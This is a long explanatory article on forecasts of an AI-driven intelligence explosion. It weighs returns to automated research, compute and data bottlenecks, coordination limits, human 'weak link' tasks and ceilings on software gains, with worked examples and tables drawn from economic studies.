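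Forethought guesses that such a workforce could cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and nothing else in the example changed, progress would become ten times as fast in under four months.

Even a loop with r below 1 could move quickly for a while. In another Forethought example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in under a year. If r is 3 instead, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. A country that needs two years to pass a law could be too slow in either case. Whether r is above 1 therefore matters more for how far the gains go than for whether society can respond.

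### Reasons to distrust the estimates

The most serious doubt about r concerns compute. AI companies were rapidly buying chips throughout the period the estimates cover, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but fairly small gains when it uses little. An estimate may therefore credit researchers with progress that depended on new chips. Chan and colleagues say this would make the estimated r too high for a software-driven explosion, in which the stock of chips hardly grows.

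Leaving compute out of research effort could cause a large error in r. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's records after 2022. In continuously compounded terms, the company's staff grew at a rate of 0.85 a year and its spending on compute at 1.3, while training efficiency across the field improved at about 1.1. Dividing the efficiency rate by the staff rate gives an r of about 1.3, above the threshold of 1. But compute took up about two thirds of the research budget. Weighting the two inputs by their shares of the budget gives a combined growth rate of 1.15, which lowers r to about 0.96, below the threshold.

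Another study, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale explain a factor of 2,700, leaving only about a 2.6-fold gain that would have appeared at any scale. Past gains are therefore a poor guide to what researchers could find with a fixed supply of compute. Progress would not necessarily stop if companies bought no more chips, since they already have enough compute to benefit from ideas that need a large scale.

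The λ value of 1.40 is also oddly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Jones's model normally keeps λ at 1 or below, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, which economists call "stepping on toes". Ho and Whitfill concede that a λ above 1 is unrealistic. They explain that the data are too poor to determine λ and β separately, and hope that their ratio is more reliable.

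Knowing r would be enough to tell whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly, because the pace depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, then β is 0.72 and each doubling takes 82% as long as the last instead of 76%. Progress then becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17. More duplication would delay this further.

The equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It predicts that enough copies of an excellent researcher could make any amount of progress in five minutes, although experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists have tested the equation mostly on growth of a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would involve growth many times faster.

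Other errors probably make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as further training on particular skills or software that helps a model use tools. These have brought large gains, and counting them would raise r. The evidence makes an r above 1 plausible after full automation, but it cannot rule out a value below 1, and historical data of this kind may never be enough to determine which is correct.

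### The loop runs in turns

When r is above 1, the equation makes software quality infinite after a finite time, at a point mathematicians call a singularity. In the 17-month example, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 19 months. Nobody working on these models expects AI to become infinitely good. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching a singularity, although many treat a singularity as the natural result of such growth.

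Part of the mistake comes from the form of the equation. Economists usually make dA/dt proportional to some power of A. (Ord uses r for this power, which is 1+λ−β, rather than for λ/β. Both are above 1 in the same cases.) If the power is above 1, A always becomes infinite in finite time. If dA/dt instead equals A · log(A), the percentage growth rate is log(A), which keeps rising, so A grows faster than any exponential. But log(A) itself grows only exponentially, so it remains finite at every date, and so does A.

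More importantly, the equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time", a term biologists use for the time between parents and their children.

Suppose each turn of the loop takes a year and squares the system's capability. Starting from 2, capability rises to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion after five years. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and sixteen times in the fifth, so the average doubling time falls from a year to about three weeks. But capability is still finite on every date, because only a finite number of turns have taken place and each has added a finite amount. Even very large gains per turn can't produce a singularity if the turns never get shorter.

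Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive turns, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains they bring. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so infinitely many turns fit into a limited time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who imagined a runner covering ever shorter stretches of a track.
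- The sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite, so the gains do not level off below some maximum.

The proof has three cases. If the first sum is infinite, only finitely many turns happen before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If the second sum is finite, capability stays below a fixed limit however many turns take place. If the first sum is finite and the second is infinite, infinitely many turns finish by a certain date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

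A 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. Suppose computer speed doubles in two years, and AI researchers running on those computers do all the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, computing speed would become infinite after four years.

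If each doubling in Solomonoff's example must take at least a month, the first five take about 46 months, and speed then doubles every month. There is no singularity, but computers become about 4,000 times as fast every year. Such a minimum is very likely in practice because every useful kind of improvement takes some time to make and test. Ord therefore regards faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity as the normal case.

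Turns must also shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If the first takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month and so on, the total grows without limit even though the turns shrink towards zero. If the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is only slightly shorter, the total is finite.

Ord uses two cases to show that whether a singularity occurs has little to do with the size of the gains. In the first, each turn multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after four turns, or about two months, it has 620 digits. In the second, the nth turn adds only 1/n. Capability rises from 1 to about 3 after two months and is still below 200 after seven years, but it reaches infinity about seventeen months later. The first case is far more worrying as a hard take-off, even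 though it has no singularity.

Generation time also affects the 17-month example, which assumes that every improvement immediately enlarges the research workforce. Suppose the workforce instead grows only once every three months, when a new system is ready. With the same λ, β and initial growth rate, software takes about 27 months to become 370 times as good. The two versions hardly differ at first, because early doublings take longer than three months. The gap widens once doublings in the original version take only a few weeks.

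*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, likewise notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next. So a laboratory that reports ever larger improvements has not shown that its loop is getting faster. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times.

Those reports would help, but they could not show in advance whether growth will reach a singularity, because that depends on the loop's whole future course. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but it would never lead to a singularity, even if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month. Growth could still be dangerous without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

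### More AI is not the same as smarter AI

The growth equation measures researchers by a single number, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly object that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would probably have little effect on the world.

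The step from software quality (A) to research labour (E) hides this problem. If A measures how efficiently AI runs, E = kA holds exactly, but the loop then produces more and more copies of a system without making it smarter. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion". If A measures how efficiently developers can train AI, they can use the savings to train a more capable system, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers that system would equal. Chan and colleagues assume that the number rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call "potentially questionable".

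Correcting for this could raise or lower r. If one brilliant researcher can do what a thousand mediocre ones cannot, gains in capability add more to research than the equation accounts for, and r is higher. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

Tadepalli separates the two kinds of progress by dividing AI research into many tasks, all of which contribute to the result. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. With a fixed number of people and chips, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, and faster improvement in one cannot make up for slow improvement in the other.

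If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. In Tadepalli's main version of the model, an AI that can do half the tasks raises research output at most sixfold, however efficient it becomes. If only capability improves, AI can do more and more tasks, but the same chips have to be split among them. The number of AI researchers stays the same while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows.

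Each kind of progress has its own version of r, which must be above 1 for the loop to speed up. For efficiency, Tadepalli divided its growth rate, 0.92 a year (continuously compounded), by the growth rate of research staff at leading laboratories, 0.86, and got 1.07. This means each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is above the factor of 2 needed to sustain the loop.

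The capability estimate starts from the length of task that AI can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023, the length at which AI succeeds half the time has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli used the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to calculate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Much of the trend comes from growing compute, so the estimate attributes only 46% of it to software.

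| | Efficiency | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | Output per unit of compute on tasks AI can do | Share of research tasks AI can do |
| What holds research back if it lags | Too few AI researchers | Tasks only people can do |
| Central estimate of returns | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95% interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Simulations with returns above 1 | 56% | 85% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The 49% depends on how Tadepalli chose the ranges, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which makes that finding more robust.

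Whether the loop accelerates may depend mainly on how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The data are patchy and cover different periods. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while the main efficiency figures cover only April 2024 to November 2025. The model also leaves out experiments' need for compute, which could slow progress further.

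The objection about students and Radford also partly applies to Tadepalli's model. Within a single task, the model still treats better work as equivalent to more work, and counts both as efficiency. If an AI were better than any person at the task of choosing which ideas to pursue, the model would represent this only as a larger supply of ordinary judgement. Some forecasters, however, expect superhuman research judgement to drive much of an intelligence explosion.

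## Would compute, data or time run short first?

The argument's third claim is that resources will last until AI has made very large gains. A bottleneck is an input or step that limits the pace of progress even when everything else speeds up. In AI research, it could be chips, data, the time experiments take, or tasks that only people can do.

Chips for experiments seem likely to run short first. Fully automating research would multiply the number of researchers almost at once, while new chip factories take years to build. How much a chip shortage would slow research is far less certain, because the best attempt to measure it produced two opposite answers.

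### One stock of chips for two jobs

AI companies need chips both to run AI researchers and to run the experiments those researchers design. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, but this doesn't account for the chips needed for experiments. It also assumes that every token the company can generate goes to the researchers, leaving none for customers. If customers used 90% of that capacity, the central estimate would fall from 20 million to 2 million.

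Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 researchers, each with 1,000 chips for experiments. If it grows to 2 million researchers without buying more chips, each will have only one chip and so very little to experiment with.

Experiments already use most of the compute that goes into AI R&D. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for the final training of its models. Coding AI has since begun to use some of this compute too. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to its internal use of coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders do not know how large that share is, but if it rose from 0.1% to 10%, for example, coding AI would now be using about a tenth of the compute that could otherwise go to experiments.

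### Can extra researchers make up for missing chips?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to a software-driven explosion. The objection's strength depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips. The elasticity is 2 if a laboratory responds by using 2% more chips per researcher, and 0 if it keeps the same mix because every researcher needs a fixed number of chips.

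Economists usually combine the two inputs like this:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here F is effective research effort, K is the compute for experiments, L is the number of researchers and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. Compute and researchers each have a weight of one half, so they matter equally at the start. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = √(K × L). The table shows how research effort changes as the number of researchers grows while the chips stay the same.

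| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 1,000 times the researchers | Research effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 266 times | No limit |

Adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a fixed limit if σ is below 1, but there is no such limit if σ is 1 or more.

The limit of 2 in the second row assumes that chips and researchers matter equally today. If researchers carried 90% of the weight in the formula and chips only 10%, the limit would be 10. A laboratory with today's chips and a single slow researcher would gain a great deal from hiring, even if its σ were 0.5. AI companies have recently added chips somewhat faster than staff, so extra researchers may now help them more than the table suggests. With an elasticity below 1, progress could therefore still speed up a lot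 at first, but not indefinitely.

The elasticity also changes the condition for a self-improving loop to speed up. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work through the three cases for a fixed stock of chips:

- If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. This is the same condition as in a model without chips.
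- If σ is exactly 1, r must be greater than 1 divided by researchers' share of the research budget. If compute takes two thirds of the budget, as one estimate for OpenAI suggests, r has to be above 3. The central estimates from past progress are only 1.2 to 1.9.
- If σ is below 1, the loop accelerates indefinitely only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed human staff would then be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

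### Two estimates from the same data

To measure σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated staff numbers, pay, the rental price of chips and the compute used to train models. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, so they could see how far companies shifted towards chips in response.

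They did this in two ways, one counting compute and the other counting how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. To see why the choice matters, suppose that chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages, companies use 100 times as much compute per researcher, and the largest training runs also grow 100-fold.

- Counting compute, the price fell by a factor of ten and companies used 100 times as much per researcher. They replaced researchers with chips very readily, and the elasticity is 2.
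- Counting large experiments, each one now needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. Companies still ran the same number per researcher. They could not replace experiments with researchers even when experiments became expensive, so the elasticity is 0.

The actual estimates were close to this. With compute counted, σ was 2.58, so a thousandfold increase in researchers would multiply research effort by about 330 in the formula above. With large experiments counted instead, σ was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

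Neither estimate is secure. The first is above 1, and the second, which allows for the size of training runs, is below 1. If compute were the right thing to count, that allowance should not have changed the result. When Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different years, companies and price calculations, the second estimate always stayed below 1. The first usually stayed above 1, but one way of calculating chip prices lowered it to 0.89.

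The second estimate also has a serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for what companies spent on compute for experiments. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The 90% figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite would mean that OpenAI spent nine times as much on experiments as on final training, rather than a third as much. Part of the gap may come from different definitions. An error of the same size every year would not affect the estimated elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time would.

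### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

The two estimates would matter less if researchers knew how large an experiment has to be. A new training method may work in a small model and fail in a large one. If so, a company has to test its ideas at close to full size, and the fixed number of such tests limits how many good ideas it can use.

Researchers can already avoid some full-size tests by training a series of small models, measuring how performance changes with size, and extending the trend to a model they have not built. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, the same chips can run 1,000 such tests instead of one at full size.

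But a single improvement of this kind doesn't remove the limit. If AI researchers learn to work with tests at a ten-thousandth of full size, they can run ten times as many tests, but that gain comes only once. For progress to keep accelerating, they would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller tests.

Better software does not solve the problem by itself either. Suppose a discovery makes training twice as efficient. A small test now needs half as many chips, but the company can also train a model that is effectively twice as large. If tests have to grow with the model, each one needs as many chips as before. The company could save chips by keeping its models at their old level instead of improving them.

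Some research needs few experiments. An AI can rewrite code to do the same calculation faster and check the result on a few chips. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where checking takes more. Chan and colleagues add that AI researchers could move towards methods that depend less on compute. If chips ran short, AI researchers would therefore switch to work that needs fewer of them before they had to stop.

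A company could measure the limit directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. It could save money by using AI researchers in place of people. It could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Outsiders would learn more from these methods than from another estimate based on 27 rough observations.

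### Data that AI can make and data it must wait for

Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People can also write examples for AI to imitate, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a system that is better at the task than they are.

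In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way round a shortage of data. The AI attempts many problems, a computer checks which attempts succeeded, and the AI learns from the results. Producing data this way takes compute, so the need for data becomes partly a need for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument that most past improvements in algorithms had the same effect as extra data. If that is right, better algorithms would ease the shortage too.

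How fast such data accumulate depends on how long it takes to learn whether an attempt worked. An AI that tests one program a minute gets 1,440 results a day. If each result required growing a cell culture for a week, one at a time, the same number would take nearly 28 years. A laboratory that grew 1,440 cultures at once could get all the results in a week, but someone would have to build and supply it, and the AI could not use the results from some cultures to plan the others.

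AI research mostly produces results quickly. An AI agent can change some training code, run it and see whether performance improves, so this cycle could continue even if human text ran short. In biology, results may be slower, more expensive and harder to interpret.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. If progress in the narrow ones feeds back into AI research, it can accelerate even if the broad ones lag, because the condition for acceleration in AI research doesn't include them. Whether broad capabilities accelerate also depends on how the benefit they get from better algorithms changes as algorithms improve. If each improvement helps them less than the one before, AI could improve quickly at mathematics, programming and its own design but slowly at running a hospital.

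The authors stress that this sharp division is a simplification, since skills from one kind of task may carry over to others. They think the benefit to general capabilities has been roughly constant so far, because test scores have risen steadily with effective compute across many orders of magnitude. But those scores come mainly from tasks that somebody can mark, where a shortage of feedback is least likely to show.

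### Steps that have to wait their turn

Some work takes a fixed amount of time however many researchers a company has. Chan and colleagues identify training runs as the most important case, because they can last three months or more. Suppose a company spends three months designing a model and three months training it. If AI did the design work instantly, the company could produce a new model every three months instead of every six, which is only twice as fast. For progress to be ten times as fast, each new model would also have to improve on the last by five times as much as before.

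Companies can avoid part of the delay by training a model further on particular skills after its main training run. More efficient software also shortens the run needed to reach a given level. If training became four times as efficient, a three-month run would take about three weeks. But a company that wants the best possible model may still use the full three months to compete with its rivals. Nobody has measured how much of the delay either method can remove.

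More chips cannot shorten every training run, because each step uses the result of the one before. The economist Phil Trammell calls this the "serial depth" of experiments. Extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish any one experiment much sooner. Nor could a laboratory avoid these steps by testing every possible model at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure large enough to store them all.

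Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models miss a more general limit. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least make twice as much of the same product, but a laboratory that doubles its researchers may only make the same discoveries twice, and the second copy of a discovery is worthless. Extra researchers help only if somebody can split the work into different useful parts and put the results together.

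Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools that let more researchers work usefully in parallel. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once and Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on the same project. In Trammell's model, the effective research workforce is the total number of researchers or the number who can work usefully with existing tools, whichever is smaller. If OpenAI had 20 million AI researchers but could coordinate only 1 million, the other 19 million would contribute nothing.

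What happens next depends on how fast the tools improve:

1. If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the limit never matters and the usual growth equation holds.
2. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
3. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation makes progress faster but doesn't make it keep accelerating.

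Past data on r can't distinguish these cases. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. There were usually too few human researchers to reach the limit, so we can learn little from history about where it is.

AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. They can start with the same knowledge, share code and experimental records instantly, and skip years of training. Trammell therefore expects automation to bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. But copies of the same AI also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it. Developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than any human team.

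Research can still speed up in other ways despite this limit. For example, a laboratory can progress faster without adding AI researchers if each one becomes better at choosing what to study. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually, and objects mainly to forecasts of its timing that ignore coordination.

Researchers could measure the limit by giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed period. Trammell proposes using the problem of improving the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much larger the group can get before this happens. Progress may also slow because the easy improvements have gone, so the test would need to account for that.

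### Tasks that only people can do

Even with enough chips, data and time, people may have to keep doing part of the research, which would limit how much AI speeds it up. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, with 90 spent on coding, analysis and running experiments, and 10 on deciding what to investigate. If AI does the coding, analysis and experiments 100 times as fast, that work takes 0.9 days. People still need 10 days to decide what to investigate, so the project takes 10.9 days and goes about nine times as fast.

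Making AI even faster at the same tasks would save less than a day. If AI instead halved the time people need to decide what to investigate, the project would take 5.9 days and go 17 times as fast. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to science. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, then:

Total speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

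Economists describe the remaining tasks as "weak links". *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every task is essential and more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Even if machines produced unlimited amounts of everything else, the scarcest task would still limit output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

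The limit depends on how easily some tasks can substitute for others. Amdahl's law assumes they can't substitute at all, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0. Even a little substitution raises the limit a great deal. By Tadepalli's formula, a fixed human staff with unlimited help from AI can produce at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times as much research as it could without AI, where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

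| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up if σ = 0 | Maximum speed-up if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

When AI does 90% of the tasks, people can spend ten times as long on each of the rest, which gives the tenfold speed-up in the middle column. If σ is 0.5, plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the scarcity of work on the others, and the limit rises to 100. Tadepalli's main version of the model uses a σ of 0.61, which gives a limit of about 370. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Knowing that AI can do 90% of research is therefore little help in estimating the speed-up until somebody has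 also measured its productivity and the strength of the bottlenecks.

Weak links can also occur inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two processes, of which AI can improve only one. If each uses half the compute and AI cuts the compute needed for one by a factor of 100, the total falls by only about half. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process. The researchers expect AI development to go through "growth spurts" of this kind. A few months of rapid acceleration would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration will continue.

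Current AI systems are still weak at some parts of research, such as debugging. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can finish in hours or days. People therefore still have a role in research, though these failures don't show how long that will last.

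### Slow links or fast automation?

Jones and Tonetti use American economic history to estimate how quickly weak links disappear. Since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but all machines had kept improving, 87% of the productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks, because weak links soon limited the gains from improving machines at their old ones.

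Growth accelerates slowly in their forecasts from this model. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private economy, growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been much faster, incomes become infinite in the model, but only around 2060. This happens only once machines take over the last weak links.

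The historical data may understate what AI can do, because no earlier machine could take over thinking in general. The record of which tasks businesses automated each year is also shaky, because Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this measurement "heroic". Their results apply to the whole economy, including building houses and looking after patients, and AI research could move much faster than the rest.

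In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a very different result. In their model, advances in fields such as software and chips can speed up research in one another, and economic growth pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years.

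Growth can accelerate even if no single feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI company that earns more as its systems improve and can then buy more chips and data. They add up the strengths of its loops, and growth accelerates if the total exceeds 1. With invented numbers, AI that improves its own software might contribute 0.6, income spent on training compute and data 0.3, and income spent on compute for research 0.2, for a total of 1.1. The number of chips, which limited the software loop, is no longer fixed, although earning money and installing chips takes longer than changing code.

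Davidson and colleagues accept that weak links slow growth, but find that these links don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough. The table above shows how this could work. If σ is 0.5 and the share of tasks that people do halves every year, the maximum speed-up quadruples every year, so research may never reach it. If automation stops when people still do a tenth of the tasks, the maximum stays at 100-fold.

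The two sides disagree mostly about how quickly AI will take over the last tasks. For AI research, Tadepalli's figures support Davidson and colleagues. In the central estimate, AI takes over people's remaining tasks more than fast enough to sustain acceleration. But the range of uncertainty includes rates too slow to do so, and the figures come from tests of software and research tasks that may be easier for AI than the ones left to people. For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti have the better historical evidence. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest. Even under the faster forecast, rivals and governments would have several years to react, unless most of the acceleration comes in the last few months.

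Weak links may protect less against an attack than against runaway growth. An AI has to overcome nearly all of them to transform an economy, but it can do great damage by breaking one. Jones gives the example of a system superhuman only at software engineering, which somebody could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

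## How far could the gains go before a ceiling?

A ceiling is the point at which a laboratory can make no further progress with the resources it has. A bottleneck only slows progress. A laboratory that runs short of chips, for example, can still improve its software and buy more chips later.

A hard take-off would do little harm if the ceiling on software gains were low. Effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year. If software could improve only tenfold in total, a self-improvement loop that reached that limit overnight would deliver one year of ordinary progress and then stop. With a billionfold limit, even a loop that stalled after a thousandfold gain would deliver three years of progress.

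### How much room software has left

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the ceiling on software gains in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started with the human brain, which performs roughly 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning. They assumed that training the first AI able to do all AI research would take 10^28. Software would then have to improve 10,000-fold before AI learned as efficiently as people do. Since both figures are uncertain, they allowed for anything from 100-fold to 1,000,000-fold.

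People don't learn as efficiently as possible either, so Davidson and Houlden also guessed how far AI could surpass the brain.

| Way to learn more efficiently than a person | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Learn from far more data than fits in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Study only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Learn from better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escape the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
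| Combine the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
| Use fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Share thoughts directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 times |

The first gain has the widest range. One rule for training language models is to use about 20 pieces of data for each parameter. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one a second. If the same rule applied to brains, a model with enough data could match a brain while using 10,000 to 100,000 times less training compute than the brain does, though brains may follow a very different rule.

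Multiplying all the low figures gives about four factors of ten, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some gains overlapped, so they lowered it to 10. Catching up with the brain adds another two to six, for a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

Reviewers objected that this range is too narrow. One asked why better learning algorithms should give at most a 30-fold gain, rather than 300-fold or 3-million-fold, when known physical laws barely constrain the answer. Davidson agreed that this guess was especially weak and that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range. The objection is strong because the upper limit of 16 is based on a judgement about what seems extreme, not on a measurement.

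Past gains are a poor guide to where the ceiling is. The largest well-documented gain in the efficiency of training language models is about 100-fold over three years, and by that standard even a million-fold gain would be large. But that figure measures the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an old model, and there may be more room to build a better model with the same compute. Other technologies have also improved much more, and the cost of a transistor fell about 100-million-fold between 1969 and 2005.

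### How a ceiling affects speed

A ceiling can slow progress long before AI reaches it. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r, the returns to research effort, falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress speeds up while r is above 1 and slows down once r is below 1. If r starts at 1.2, progress speeds up for only the first sixth of the distance, which is two factors of ten if the ceiling is 12 factors of ten away. If r starts at 3.6, progress speeds up for nearly three quarters of the distance.

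The simulation has two other main parameters:

- **The initial speed-up** is how much faster software improves once AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace every researcher. Answers from five AI researchers implied that software progress would become 10 or 28 times as fast, depending on how the survey put the question. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, centred on 8, partly because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.
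- **The starting value of r** ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. They began with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. They raised it to 4 to account for smarter AI and for improvements made after the main training run, then lowered it to 1.2 because chips would be fixed and ideas would get harder to find. The central value therefore depends more on these adjustments than on the original data.

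Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges, keeping compute constant. More than three years of AI progress fitted into one year in 57% of the runs, and more than ten years in 18%. They round these figures to 60% and 20%, and warn against trusting the exact numbers. The chances of the same gains within four months were about 40% and 10%.

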